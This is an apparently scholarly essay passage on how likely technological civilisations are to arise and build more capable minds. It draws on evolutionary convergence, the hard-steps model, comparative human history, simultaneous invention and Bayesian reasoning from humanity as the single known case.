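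Lineweaver also argues that if human-like intelligence were so useful, it would have evolved independently on separate continents, and it hasn't. But the sample is small. Australia, South America, Madagascar and New Zealand have all spent tens of millions of years more or less isolated from other land. If each had a 50% chance of producing a technological species by now, there would be about a 6% chance that none of them did. If each had a 20% chance, there would be a 41% chance that none did. The absence of such a species on all four therefore counts against the idea that one is bound to appear, but not against the idea that one has a fair chance of appearing.

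The first technological species on any planet will also find itself alone, even if ten more would have evolved over the next fifty million years. Humans have reached and transformed all four of those landmasses, so we won't find out what their animals would have evolved into.

Biologists made the case against convergence long before Lineweaver. George Gaylord Simpson argued in 1964 that humans were a quirky product of a particular history, and that no extinct species has ever evolved again. Carl Sagan replied that the search was for any creatures able to build radio telescopes, rather than for humans, and that many routes, each unlikely, might lead to them. If there were 1,000 independent routes, each with a 1-in-1,000 chance, the chance of at least one succeeding would be about 63%. The biologist Ernst Mayr answered that hardly any lineages had taken such routes. He thought intelligence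 had evolved in only one of the more than 28 phyla, the main groups of animals, with octopuses and their relatives as a doubtful second case.

### Are unique inventions really unique?

Geerat Vermeij, a palaeontologist at the University of California, Davis, suspected that some apparently unique innovations had evolved more than once. According to UC Davis' *Life, the Remake*, he reviewed 23 that biologists believed to be unique, including feathers, sex and human language, and another 55 that had evolved repeatedly. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) reports that the supposedly unique ones were significantly more likely to date from before about 540 million years ago. Vermeij also looked at groups of species that had each independently evolved the same fairly recent innovation, such as a shell tooth that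 some snails use to attack prey. Between half and three-quarters of the groups with a fossil record had five species or fewer. Groups that small can easily die out and leave no trace, so an ancient innovation may look unique because the other lineages that evolved it have vanished.

The single-celled organism *Paulinella* shows how an evolutionary step could wrongly appear to have happened only once. Plants and algae can use sunlight because an ancestor took in a bacterium over a billion years ago and kept it, and biologists long regarded this as a unique event. *Paulinella* did much the same with a different bacterium about 100 million years ago. Only three species are known. If they had lived and died out a billion years ago, we would almost certainly not know about them.

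Vermeij's explanation suits photosynthesis better than language, because language is recent. Another talking, toolmaking species from the past few million years would probably have left bones and tools. Neanderthals did leave them and may well have talked, but they were so closely related to us that they hardly count as an independent case. There is also some evidence on the other side. *Repeated evolution and the impact of evolutionary history on adaptation* cites work by Gina Conte and colleagues, who found that the longer ago two species had separated, the less likely they were to adapt through the same genetic changes.

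This dispute is part of a wider one about the role of chance in evolution. In *Wonderful Life* (1989), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould imagined letting evolution run again from the distant past. *Replaying evolution* (Blount, 2017) explains that Gould expected a very different living world, because he thought the results were highly sensitive to the details of history. Simon Conway Morris had studied the same 508-million-year-old fossils that inspired Gould's book, and came to nearly the opposite conclusion. He collected hundreds of examples of convergence, such as sabre teeth in both marsupials and cats, and flight in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats. He expects evolution to produce something like humans wherever it gets far enough, but doubts that it starts on many planets, which is why he called his book *Life's Solution: Inevitable Humans in a Lonely Universe* (2003).

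Biologists can replay evolution on a small scale. In 1988 Richard Lenski started 12 identical populations of the bacterium *E. coli*, and all 12 evolved to grow faster and to have larger cells. After about 31,000 generations, just one population also became able to feed on citrate in the presence of oxygen. Blount, Lenski and a colleague restarted that population from frozen samples of different ages, and the ability evolved again only in samples from after generation 20,000. Some earlier mutation had evidently made the ability more likely to evolve. So the experiment produced both predictable improvements and a major innovation that depended on the population's history.

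The philosopher Rachell Powell takes a similar middle position about minds in *Contingency and Convergence* (2020). She argues that brains, image-forming eyes and the ability to learn about objects evolved separately in vertebrates, arthropods and molluscs, so we have some reason to expect minds on other planets with life. Cumulative, technological culture like ours has not evolved repeatedly, and she regards it as much more of an accident. Her position fits the animal evidence better than either Gould's or Conway Morris's. If she is right, many planets may have animals with minds like those of crows, but very few may have technological species.

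### Luck or slow oxygen?

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noticed that humans had appeared fairly late in the life of a habitable planet. We took more than four billion years to evolve, and the brightening Sun will probably make Earth too hot for complex life in about another billion. (Carter thought more time was left, but later climate models lowered the estimate.) Evolution and the ageing of stars are separate processes, so there is no obvious reason they should take about the same time. If intelligence usually evolved much faster, we would expect to find ourselves on a younger Earth. Carter concluded that intelligence usually takes far longer to evolve than a planet stays habitable. In that case, it never evolves on nearly all planets, and on the few where it does, it tends to appear late.

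Suppose intelligence requires *n* unlikely steps in a fixed order, each with a small chance *λ* of happening in any billion years. The chance that all of them have happened by time *t* is roughly

$$P(t) \approx \frac{(\lambda t)^n}{n!}$$

On the planets that succeed, the last step comes on average after a fraction *n*/(*n* + 1) of the habitable period, which is 50% for one step and 80% for four. On Earth, the last step came after about 4.2 of the planet's 5.2 billion habitable years, or 81%. The average doesn't depend on *λ*, so the timing is much the same whether a step typically takes a hundred billion years or a hundred trillion, and the inhabitants can't work out from the date how lucky they were.

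Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, tried to estimate the luck involved. They started by assuming almost nothing about how long each step typically takes, giving equal weight to every power of ten from a few minutes to ten billion billion years. They then updated these weights using the dates of the steps on Earth. The table gives the weight on the possibility that a planet like Earth has a better than 1% chance of producing intelligence in time.

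| Steps in the model | Weight before using the dates | Weight after |
|---|---|---|
| Life, intelligence | 42% | 2.6% |
| Life, complex cells, intelligence | 27% | 0.2% |
| Life, complex cells, sex, intelligence | 18% | 0.03% |

These figures depend heavily on the starting assumptions, as Snyder-Beattie and colleagues acknowledge. The dates rule out steps that are typically very fast, but they don't show whether the steps are slow or extremely slow, so the weight on extremely slow steps comes from the range of waits assumed at the start. With three steps and an upper limit of 40 billion years on the typical wait for each, 10% of the weight would fall on planets with a better than 10% chance. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider limits that low unreasonable, given how little anyone knows about how life or complex cells began. Finding a second, independent origin of life would change the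 result much more, because it would make extremely long waits for that step very unlikely.

Mills and colleagues reject Carter's starting premise that it is hard to imagine what could have delayed us. Earth's air had almost no oxygen for roughly the first half of the planet's history. Judging by the highest permanent settlements, people need at least 53–59% of today's oxygen level, and the air has reliably contained that much only for the last 400 million years or so, about 9% of Earth's history. On this view, we appeared late because the planet became suitable late, and intelligence may have evolved fairly quickly after that.

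They also offer reasons why a step might happen only once without being improbable. The first species to evolve a trait can take up all the opportunities for it. *Priority effects inhibit the repeated evolution of phototrophy* argues that two groups of microbes evolved the ability to use light for energy, by completely different chemical routes, and then kept other microbes from evolving it. A species can also destroy the conditions in which it arose, as early life did when it filled the air with oxygen. Something similar may apply to humans if our ancestors drove other intelligent hominins to extinction.

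Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had already tested the effect of late oxygen by changing their model so that land vertebrates could not evolve until oxygen was high, and intelligence could not evolve until there were land vertebrates. This raised the probability of fast steps, but more than 60% of the total probability still fell on cases where a planet has less than one chance in a trillion of evolving intelligence.

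The oxygen explanation also leaves part of Carter's coincidence in place, because we would still need to know why the rise of oxygen took up nearly all the time the planet had. Mills and colleagues suggest that once microbes were producing oxygen, the rest was only a matter of time, and that other planets may be faster or slower than Earth. They admit that if the rise of oxygen was itself unlikely, the hard steps would be geological instead of evolutionary. They claim to have a testable alternative to Carter's argument, not a refutation of it. If they are right, telescopes should find that oxygen-rich air is common on older Earth-like planets.

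More recently, Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026) argue in *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* that the hardest steps were the genetic code and symbolic language, because each needed both a code and an interpreter, and a code and its interpreter are of little use without each other. A gene does nothing without the machinery that reads it, and genes carry the instructions for that machinery. Similarly, a new word is useless to its inventor until somebody else understands it. This is a conjecture, supported so far by an analysis of simplified models, but it agrees with the animal evidence that the gap between apes and humans has more to do with communication than with solving puzzles.

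Most of these steps come long before technology, so they affect how many technological civilisations there are, not what they do. If Snyder-Beattie and colleagues are right, ours may be the only one in the observable universe. A claim about nearly all technological civilisations would then be about very few civilisations, perhaps too far apart ever to learn of one another.

### From clever animals to radios

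A species can be intelligent for a very long time without coming close to developing electronics. Dolphins, for example, have had large brains for about 20 million years. Technology seems to require several other conditions, which are easier to identify by comparing animals that meet different ones.

| | Handles objects with | Lives on land | Learns from others | Keeps adding to earlier inventions |
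|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Caledonian crow | Beak and feet | Yes | Some | Perhaps slightly |
| Octopus | Eight arms | No | Little | No |
| Bottlenose dolphin | Mouth | No | A lot | No sign of it |
| Elephant | Trunk | Yes | A lot | No sign of it |
| Chimpanzee | Hands | Yes | A lot | Very little |
| Human | Hands | Yes | A lot | Yes |

The last column is cumulative culture, in which each generation adds to what earlier ones learned. No individual could invent a radio from nothing. In 2012 Lewis Dean and colleagues gave groups of children, chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys a puzzle box with three stages, each of which built on the one before and gave a better reward. After 30 hours, only one of 33 chimpanzees had reached the third stage, and no capuchin ever did. In five of the eight groups of children, at least two children got there within two and a half hours. The more the children talked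 to each other, copied each other and shared their rewards, the further they tended to get.

Simpler forms of this ability are more widespread than people used to think. In a 2024 study, Alice Bridges and colleagues gave bumblebees a box that took two steps to open, with no reward for the first step. Bees left alone with it for up to 24 days never solved it, but five of 15 bees that spent time with a trained bee learned how. Bumblebees can evidently learn from others something they wouldn't discover by themselves. Only humans seem able to keep adding steps more or less indefinitely, and language makes this much easier.

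A technological species also needs something to grip with. Dolphins might understand a lathe and still be unable to build one. Hands are not the only body part that can grip. An elephant's trunk, Lineweaver's example of an arbitrary trait, can pick up a single peanut. Octopuses have very capable arms, but those of most species live for only a year or two and never meet their parents, so they cannot learn from them.

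Living on land matters mainly because it allows fire. People used fire to cook, to bake clay and then to extract metals from rock, and radios need metal. Copper melts at 1,085°C. The hottest springs on the sea floor reach only about 400°C, which would melt tin and lead but not copper or iron. Radio waves also fade within metres in seawater, while sound carries for many kilometres, so an ocean species would have little use for a radio even if it could make one. Nobody knows of a practical way to build electronics without fire, though someone may yet find one, perhaps by breeding organisms that deposit metals.

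Even on land, fire needs enough oxygen. Amedeo Balbi and Adam Frank argued in *The oxygen bottleneck for technospheres* (2023) that open-air burning requires air with about 18% oxygen, compared with 21% on Earth today. Mills and colleagues, who include Frank, put the threshold at 87.8% of the present level. Humans can survive on only 11% or 12% oxygen, so a planet with 15% could support people as intelligent as we are who could never light an open fire. Without fire, they might go a million years without metal tools, even if they had poetry, law and mathematics.

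These conditions suggest that technological species resemble us in some respects. They probably live on land, handle objects precisely, live long enough to teach and learn, and communicate in detail. Since they depend on learning from each other, they may well care about prestige too. But none of the conditions requires a species to divide into hostile groups or love its young, both of which affect whether it would build more capable minds. Even humans, who met all the conditions, went without metal for most of their existence, though separate societies later developed some of the same major inventions, such as farming.

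### Could evolution take intelligence away again?

In Karl Schroeder's science-fiction novel *Permanence* (2002), humans explore the galaxy and discover that intelligence never lasts. Species travel between the stars for millions of years and then gradually stop thinking. The astronomer Milan Ćirković's essay on the novel, also titled *Permanence*, treats this as a serious scientific hypothesis. Natural selection keeps a trait only while its benefits outweigh its drawbacks. Fish that live in dark caves have lost their eyes, and intelligence could be lost in the same way if the conditions that favoured it disappeared.

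One of Schroeder's characters compares humans with crocodiles. People could drain a swamp or invent equipment for living in it, but wars, revolutions and breakdowns would occur over thousands or millions of years. Whenever the technology failed, the crocodiles would take over again, because they only have to swim and eat. The character adds that thinking is for problems we haven't mastered. We throw a stone without working out its path, and a species that had fully mastered physics might use physics with as little thought. *Fermi's Paradox* (2009) calls this the "rare mind" hypothesis.

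In 1987, the palaeontologist David Raup speculated that animals on other planets might evolve the ability to communicate by radio, without any intelligence or technology. Such animals could keep transmitting for much longer than a civilisation whose habits change every century.

*Adaptationism Fails to Resolve Fermi's Paradox* (Ćirković, Dragićević and Berić-Bjedov, 2005) raises several objections, none presented as decisive. The most important is that a civilisation can foresee the danger. It could build layers of safeguards, each ready to take over if the previous one failed, and keep adding more. Cultural change also need not follow the rules of natural selection, especially once machines do much of the thinking. The argument also depends on a species eventually running out of new problems, but mathematics alone seems to offer an unlimited supply.

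They also point out that a species which kept its technology for millions of years would have had plenty of time to leave enormous, durable structures in space, and astronomers have found none. They accuse some biologists of a double standard for saying that natural selection readily produced intelligence on Earth because it was so useful, but would hardly ever do so elsewhere.

The speed of the process matters more to the claim about more capable minds than any of these objections does. A gene that slightly reduced intelligence but gave its carriers 1% more surviving children would take about 900 generations to spread from 1% of the population to 99%, or around 23,000 years with human generations. Losing intelligence altogether would take many such changes. Shostak expects AI within 150 years of radio, and Dick, more cautiously, within a thousand. Evolution could therefore prevent a civilisation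 from building more capable minds only if, for some other reason, it had already gone tens of thousands of years without doing so.

It is easier to imagine evolution removing intelligence afterwards, since large brains use so much energy. If machines grew the food, cured the diseases and made the decisions, people with smaller brains might do just as well as everyone else, and natural selection would do little to preserve larger brains.

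## Do isolated human societies invent the same things?

Human history comes closer than animal evolution to a repeated experiment on technology, because people with much the same brains lived apart on different continents for thousands of years. The best comparison is between the Old World (Africa, Europe and Asia) and the Americas. People had reached the Americas from Siberia by about 15,000 years ago, when everyone on Earth still lived by hunting and gathering, and rising seas covered the land route by about 11,000 years ago. Outside the Arctic, the two populations then had very little contact until 1492. Norse sailors landed in Newfoundland around the year 1000 and Polynesians probably met South Americans around 1200, but the Americas already had farms, cities and writing by then.

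### The Old World and the Americas

The dates in the table are approximate, and new excavations often push them back.

| | Old World | Americas |
|---|---|---|
| Farming | 9500 BC, Middle East | 8000 BC, Mexico |
| Cities | 3500 BC, Mesopotamia | 2600 BC, Peru |
| States | 3300 BC, Mesopotamia | 100 BC, Mexico |
| Writing | 3200 BC, Mesopotamia | 300 BC, Mexico and Guatemala |
| Formal calendar | 2500 BC, Egypt | 300 BC, Guatemala |
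| Bronze | 3000 BC, Middle East | By AD 900, Andes |
| Wheeled vehicles | 3500 BC, Mesopotamia and Europe | None |
| Smelted iron | 1200 BC, Middle East | None |

People made some of these inventions independently more than once. *Scale and information-processing thresholds in Holocene social evolution* (Shin, Price and colleagues, 2020) counts about a dozen regions where people took up farming independently. Writing has at least three separate origins, in Mesopotamia, China and Mesoamerica (Mexico and its southern neighbours). The Maya also had a symbol for zero, which they can't have learned from anyone in the Old World.

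But a stage that looks necessary from one hemisphere's history may be optional. The Inca ruled perhaps ten million people without writing, keeping their records on knotted cords called quipus.

Mesoamerican potters put wheels and axles on small clay animals, so they had the idea of the wheel, but nobody in the Americas is known to have built a cart. Shin and colleagues point to the lack of animals that could carry people or heavy loads. Llamas could carry a light pack but not a rider. The lack of such animals probably explains most of it, though a wheelbarrow needs no animal and nobody built those either.

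The absence of iron is weaker evidence against convergence. The Old World took about 1,800 years to get from bronze to iron, while Andean smiths had been making bronze for only six or seven centuries when the Spanish arrived.

Two hemispheres are also very few cases for testing a claim about 95% of civilisations. Suppose every possible success rate is equally likely at the start. If *n* isolated societies out of *n* then develop writing, the chance that the true rate is above 95% is 1 − 0.95ⁿ⁺¹. For two out of two, that is 14%. If we add Australia, where people had no cities or writing when the British arrived in 1788, two out of three have succeeded and the chance falls to 1.4%. For the chance to reach 95%, we would need 58 successes out of 58. Australia may not be a fair test, since few of its plants suited farming and its rainfall is erratic. But even without Australia, human history has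 too few isolated societies to establish that anything is near-universal among civilisations.

### Is there a common path?

Researchers can get more cases by comparing many societies within each hemisphere, though these societies are less isolated from each other. Turchin, Currie and colleagues (2018) did this in *Quantitative historical analysis uncovers a single dimension of complexity*, using the Seshat databank. They used 414 records of societies in 30 regions, at hundred-year intervals from the beginnings of farming to just before industrialisation. They coded 51 variables and combined them into nine measures, such as population, government, writing and money.

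The method, principal component analysis, finds the single scale that accounts for as much of the variation between societies as possible. That scale accounted for 77% of the variation. If the nine measures had been unrelated, it would have accounted for about a ninth, or 11%. Societies with large populations usually had officials, roads, writing and money too.

They also checked whether the same pattern held in places that had no contact with each other. For example, they left out North America, worked out how the nine measures went together everywhere else, and used the result to predict each measure for North American societies from the other eight. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the median score was 0.91 for North America and 0.74 for South America. These are impressive results for continents with independent histories, but the score for South-East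 Asia was only 0.08. Turchin and colleagues attribute low scores mainly to small samples, but South America did well with five records, and South-East Asia had eight.

Shin and colleagues accept the 77% but think it hides a more interesting pattern. For example, a straight line through points along a wavy line can capture 98% of the variation and still miss the wave. Looking for a wave in the Seshat data, they found that societies on average first grew in population and territory, then improved their writing, records and money, and then grew again. They suggest that a society cannot grow past a certain size unless it can process more information.

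Most of the Old World regions went through all three phases, but most of the American ones never reached the second. Cahokia, a city near modern St Louis, came close in about 1200. The Inca grew large with few of the usual information systems. So the two hemispheres may have followed different paths. However, the sample leaves out Teotihuacan, the Aztecs and the Maya, who had the most complete writing system in the Americas.

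There are other reasons for caution. Turchin and colleagues chose measures we would expect to rise together, which made them more likely to find a single scale. They had no evidence for about 18% of the data points and filled the gaps with statistical estimates. A newer analysis, *Inferring Stochastic Dynamics Reveals Atypicality and Irreversibility in Social Change* (2026), avoids these estimates and tracks size and information processing separately. *The Characteristic Time Scale of Cultural Evolution* (2022) notes that the sample also leans towards relatively complex, settled societies.

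Researchers disagree on whether societies come in distinct types. *The two types of society* (Miranda and Freeman, 2020) found two broad groups in an improved version of the data. Shin and colleagues also saw two clusters, but concluded that they were probably an artefact of when each region's records begin.

The records stop just before industrialisation, which is their most important limitation for the question of thinking machines. Even if every society followed the same path from village to empire, we couldn't infer that empires go on to build computers.

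### Did Tasmania lose its technology?

Most regions in Seshat also had periods of decline, but useful inventions often outlasted the state that used them, as writing and coins did in Italy after the fall of Rome.

Tasmania is the best-known case of an isolated people supposedly losing much of its technology. Rising seas cut the island off from mainland Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich, 2004) reports that Tasmanians had only about 24 kinds of tool when Europeans arrived, while people 200 km to the north had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, spear-throwers and fishing nets. At the Rocky Cape site, there was one bone tool for every three stone tools 7,000 years ago and one for every 15 about 4,000 years ago. Bone tools disappeared about 3,500 years ago.

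Henrich's explanation is that too few people were learning from one another. In his model, everyone in each generation tries to copy the most skilled person. Most do worse, but a few do better by luck or experiment, and a larger group is more likely to include someone who does better. The average skill then changes in each generation by

$$\Delta \bar z = -\alpha + \beta(\varepsilon + \ln N)$$

where *N* is the number of people who learn from one another, *α* is the typical loss in copying, *β* is how much the copies vary, and *ε* is a constant of about 0.58. For a skill whose typical loss is seven times the variation, a group needs about 600 learners to keep up its standard. If the loss is nine times the variation, it needs about 4,550. A population that fell from 10,000 to 2,000 would therefore keep the easier skill and gradually lose the harder one.

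In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) reply that bone points are the only artefact Tasmanians are known to have given up, and that these were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. Tasmanians went on making woven baskets, waterproof shelters and seaworthy bark canoes, which are all harder to make and would be expected to disappear first if Tasmanians were losing difficult skills.

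Other supposed losses are also doubtful. Taylor's *The polemics of making fire in Tasmania* traces the claim that Tasmanians forgot how to make fire to a few ambiguous historical sources, with no archaeological evidence to support it. Fish bones vanish from Tasmanian sites about 3,800 years ago, but one archaeologist has suggested that the earlier bones came from the stomachs of seals. Henrich answers that seal bones still appear after the fish bones stop. He adds that his argument would hold even if Tasmanians had never fished, because it would still be odd for islanders in a cool climate not to.

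Evidence for the general theory that larger populations develop more complex toolkits is mixed. Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that compared population size with at least one other possible cause of complex toolkits, and only two supported a link with population size. In *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues object that census population is the wrong measure, because people also learn from neighbouring groups. They cite laboratory experiments in which larger groups did better. In *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, however, paper plane designs improved over successive generations when people saw one earlier plane before making their own, but not when they saw two or four.

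The evidence for a broad decline in Tasmania therefore looks weak. The claim also has an ugly history, since generations of writers described Tasmanians as among the most primitive people on Earth and said they had died out, though their descendants still live there. But even if Tasmanians lost almost nothing, the case counts against convergence, because two populations that began with much the same culture had very different tools after ten thousand years apart.

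A planet of billions is unlikely to forget how to make computers the way a small island stopped making bone points. But *N* in Henrich's model is the number of people who learn a particular skill from each other, and for making the most advanced chips that number is quite small. A war that left most people alive could still set a civilisation back by decades if it killed the few thousand who have that skill.

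### Simultaneous discovery

On 14 February 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray each filed papers for a telephone at the US Patent Office. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. *Progression of the Inevitable* dates them between 1420 and 1901 and gives the example of the steamboat, which had five claimants. According to AcaWiki's *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, Ogburn and Thomas concluded that inventions are inevitable once the preconditions are in place, and that they don't depend on any single inventor. The psychologist Dean Simonton later combined this list with others to get 1,546 cases, according to Kelly (2010).

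The sociologist Robert Merton went further, arguing in a 1961 passage quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science* that all scientific discoveries are in principle multiple, so the discoveries that need a special explanation are those made only once. For example, the chemist Henry Cavendish left many of his discoveries unpublished, and other people made them again. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), Merton noted that this idea was itself a multiple discovery, since scholars had been coming up with it independently for well over a century.

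INSEAD Knowledge mentions that critics attacked the 1922 list for being vague about what counts as the same invention. We also can't use a list of coincidences to work out how common they are, because it leaves out everything that only one person discovered.

The main weakness for our purposes is that the discoverers shared a culture. Bell and Gray were both trying to improve the telegraph. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace had both read Thomas Malthus on population before they thought of natural selection. Merton himself explained multiple discoveries by saying that scientists who are far apart respond to "much the same social and intellectual forces". A standard formula for correlated cases gives an idea of how much this matters:

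$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n - 1)\rho}$$

If five steamboat inventors had circumstances with a correlation (*ρ*) of 0.9, they count for about as much as 1.1 independent inventors.

These lists are good evidence that a connected civilisation doesn't depend on any one person for its inventions. If one laboratory had refused to work on AI, another would probably have made the same advances a few years later. But the lists give us little idea of what a civilisation with a separate science would invent.

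### Science, industry and Song China

Several of the steps that led to AI happened only once and then spread. The permanent system of societies and journals through which scientists check each other's experiments developed in seventeenth-century Europe, although people in many places did experiments. In eleventh-century Cairo, for example, Ibn al-Haytham used them to test theories of light and vision. Industrialisation began in Britain in the late eighteenth century. Electronic computers appeared in Britain and the United States in the 1940s.

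The first society to industrialise gave the others no time to do so independently, so the lack of independent cases doesn't show that these steps were unlikely. Writing appeared in the Americas nearly 3,000 years after it did in Mesopotamia. If the Americas had been equally late to industrialise, they would have done so in about AD 4700, but British steamships were crossing the Atlantic by 1838. The same problem arises in biology when the first species to evolve a trait leaves no room for others to evolve it.

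Historians therefore argue about societies that came close. The usual example is Song China (960–1279), which had printing, paper money, gunpowder, the compass and furnaces that burned coke. In the 1960s, the historian Robert Hartwell estimated that it produced about 125,000 tons of iron in 1078, several times England's output in the early 1700s, though later historians have questioned the figure. In 1313, soon after the dynasty fell, the official Wang Zhen described a water-powered machine that spun hemp on 32 spindles.

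Eric Jones, in *Growth Recurring* (1988), treated economic growth as a natural tendency that rulers and invaders usually suppress, and Song China as a brief exception. On this view, industrialisation was likely to happen somewhere eventually. The Jurchen, a people from Manchuria, did conquer northern China in 1127, and the Mongols took the rest by 1279. But China later had long periods of peace under the Ming and Qing dynasties and still didn't industrialise, so invasion can't be the whole explanation for why it didn't.

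Mark Elvin argued in 1973 that late imperial China farmed so efficiently by traditional methods, and had such cheap labour, that few people had reason to invest in machines. Robert Allen (2009) makes a similar argument about Britain, where wages were high and coal was cheap. He calculated that a spinning jenny was a good investment in England, a poor one in France and a losing one in India.

In *The Great Divergence* (2000), Kenneth Pomeranz puts more weight on luck. He thinks the richest part of China was about as prosperous as England until the late eighteenth century, and that Britain pulled ahead because its coal was conveniently located and it could get cotton and sugar from the Americas. Joel Mokyr (2016) credits a European culture in which scholars wanted useful knowledge and could move to a rival state if their ruler disliked their ideas.

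If prices and coal were decisive, the conditions for industrialisation would probably recur, given enough regions and centuries. If Mokyr is right, that might take much longer. Neither view directly affects the claim about more capable minds, which covers only civilisations that already have electronics. But how a civilisation reached electronics may affect what it does next. If societies industrialise only where machines are cheaper than workers, as Allen's account suggests, then nearly every society with electronics has long replaced workers with machines and would have the same reason to automate mental work. Allen's explanation is therefore one of the more favourable to the claim, even though it makes industrialisation depend on local conditions.

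### Calculators, automata and artificial servants

We can apply the same test of independence to the history of AI.

| | Examples | Separate origins |
|---|---|---|
| Aids to counting and records | Chinese counting rods, Inca quipus | At least two |
| Machines with gears that calculate | The Greek Antikythera mechanism, Blaise Pascal's adding machine | One or two, all in the Old World |
| Stories of artificial servants or living tools | Greek, Chinese, Peruvian | At least two |
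| Programmable electronic computers | Britain and the United States, 1940s | One |
| AI research | United States and Britain, 1950s | One |

The counting aids support the view that any large society wants help with mental work, since rulers on both sides of the Atlantic had to keep track of people and taxes. The Antikythera mechanism, which used bronze gears to predict eclipses about 2,000 years ago, is a more mixed example. No known device matched its complexity for roughly the next thousand years, so a society can build an ingenious calculator without developing the idea much further.

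Stories about artificial people are widespread. In the *Iliad*, the god Hephaestus has golden maidservants who can think and speak. In a Chinese tale from the *Liezi*, an inventor shows a king a singing, dancing man made of leather and wood, which enrages the king by winking at his concubines. These stories could have influenced each other, since people, goods and tales travelled across Asia. But the Moche of Peru, who can't have heard them, painted scenes in about AD 600 or 700 in which weapons and household objects grow arms and legs and take humans prisoner. The *Popol Vuh*, a Maya book from after the Spanish conquest, has a similar revolt, in which cooking pots and grindstones attack a race of wooden people.

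People on both sides of the Atlantic imagined creations that could act on their own, and worried about losing control of them, long before anyone could build one. This is some evidence that other human societies would also want artificial servants, though not necessarily that other species would. But most of these imagined creations are slaves or rebels, and few are wiser than their makers. The wooden people in the *Popol Vuh*, for example, fail because they have no minds. Someone who wants a tireless servant has no obvious reason to want one more intelligent than themselves.

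The Soviet Union is the nearest thing to a second trial for computers and AI. Sergei Lebedev's team in Kyiv had an electronic computer running by 1950, with little access to Western designs. In the early 1950s, official writers condemned cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, as a bourgeois pseudoscience. Within a decade the government had embraced it, and in 1974 a Soviet program won the first World Computer Chess Championship. Two hostile political systems with very different official philosophies did much the same research, which makes it more likely that a civilisation would attempt AI whatever its politics. But the two efforts were not fully independent, because Soviet engineers had learned the same physics and mathematics as their rivals, and in the late 1960s their government decided to copy IBM's computers.

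## What do one known case and the lack of visible alien machines tell us?

Earth has had no fully independent second trial, so humanity is still a single case. Astronomers have searched for another civilisation for more than sixty years and have found no sign of one, biological or artificial.

### How much one success is worth

Let *p* be the share of technological civilisations that build more capable minds, out of those that last long enough to have the chance. If every value is equally likely at first, as in the calculation about writing in isolated societies, there is a 5% chance that *p* is above 95%. Counting humanity as a success, although it hasn't finished, raises the chance to

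$$P(p > 0.95) = 1 - 0.95^2 = 9.75\%$$

After one success, the chance that more than half of civilisations build such minds rises from 50% to 75%. One success is therefore decent evidence that most civilisations build them, but weak evidence that nearly all do.

The answer also depends on where we start.

| Starting assumption about *p* | Chance that *p* exceeds 95%, before | After one success |
|---|---|---|
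| Every value is equally likely | 5% | 9.75% |
| Every power of ten from 0.1% to 100% is equally likely | 0.7% | 5% |
| Values near 0% or 100% are likelier than those in between | 14% | 28% |

The last row suits someone who suspects that the main obstacles are the same everywhere, so that nearly all civilisations succeed or nearly all fail. It uses a standard formula that weights each value of $p$ in proportion to $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. The three starting points differ from one another by more than the evidence changes any of them.

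Astronomers met the same problem when they asked how easily life begins. Life appeared on Earth within a few hundred million years of the planet becoming cool enough for it. Spiegel and Turner (2011), in *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth*, showed that inferring from this early date that life starts easily depends mostly on the starting assumptions, and that the date is also consistent with life being very rare. They expected that finding a second, independent origin of life would be far more informative.

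A second technological civilisation would help in the same way, especially if it had failed to build a more capable mind. If every value of *p* is equally likely at the start, adding one long-lived failure to our success cuts the chance that *p* exceeds 95% from 9.75% to 0.7%.

### Who asks the question?

Even the rise to 9.75% assumes that we are looking at a randomly chosen civilisation. Spiegel and Turner point out that we cannot make the same assumption about planets with life: "We had to find ourselves on a planet that has life on it". Every observer would find life on their own planet, whether life was common or very rare. This is a selection effect, a bias that arises because only certain cases can be observed, or only certain observers can ask the question.

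Something similar may apply to AI. If only civilisations that are already building more capable minds wonder how common this is, everyone who asks will find that their own civilisation is doing it. Our example would then add nothing, and the chance would stay at 5%. For cases in between, suppose a civilisation that builds such minds is *k* times as likely to ask as one that doesn't. The probability that a civilisation asking the question is a builder is then

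$$\frac{kp}{kp + (1 - p)}$$

| Builders are | Chance that *p* exceeds 95% |
|---|---|
| Half as likely to ask | 12.3% |
| Equally likely to ask | 9.75% |
| Twice as likely | 8.0% |
| Ten times as likely | 6.0% |
| The only ones who ask | 5% |

The bias could run in either direction. Builders may ask the question more often, since interest in it has grown on Earth as AI has improved. But Butler raised it in 1863, and MacGowan and Ordway applied it to other planets in 1966, when computers could do very little. A civilisation that had banned such minds might also argue about the ban for thousands of years and write more books about it than we have. The table suggests that the bias makes only a few percentage points of difference.

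### What the timing adds

When life and technology appeared on Earth can be informative, even if the fact that they appeared is not. Life began in the first fifth of Earth's habitable period and technology appeared in the last fifth. If intelligence usually takes billions of years to evolve, it will appear only on planets where life began early, so we may exist only because life began early here. Kipping (2020), in *An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival*, allowed for this and still found that the dates favour quick-starting life by a factor of at least three. For intelligence, he found 3:2 odds that it rarely evolves. In *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs* (2025), he used an earlier date for the last common ancestor of all living things and raised the odds for quick-starting life to more than 10:1.

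We can apply the same reasoning to AI. Suppose technological civilisations last 3,000 years after inventing radio, and Earth builds a more capable mind within 150 years of radio. If the chance of building one in any given century were tiny, the few civilisations that succeeded would do so at roughly random times, and only 5% of them would succeed within 150 years. If the chance were 90% per century, about 97% of all civilisations would succeed within that time. Earth's speed would then favour the high rate by a factor of about 19, even if only civilisations that build such minds ever ask the question.

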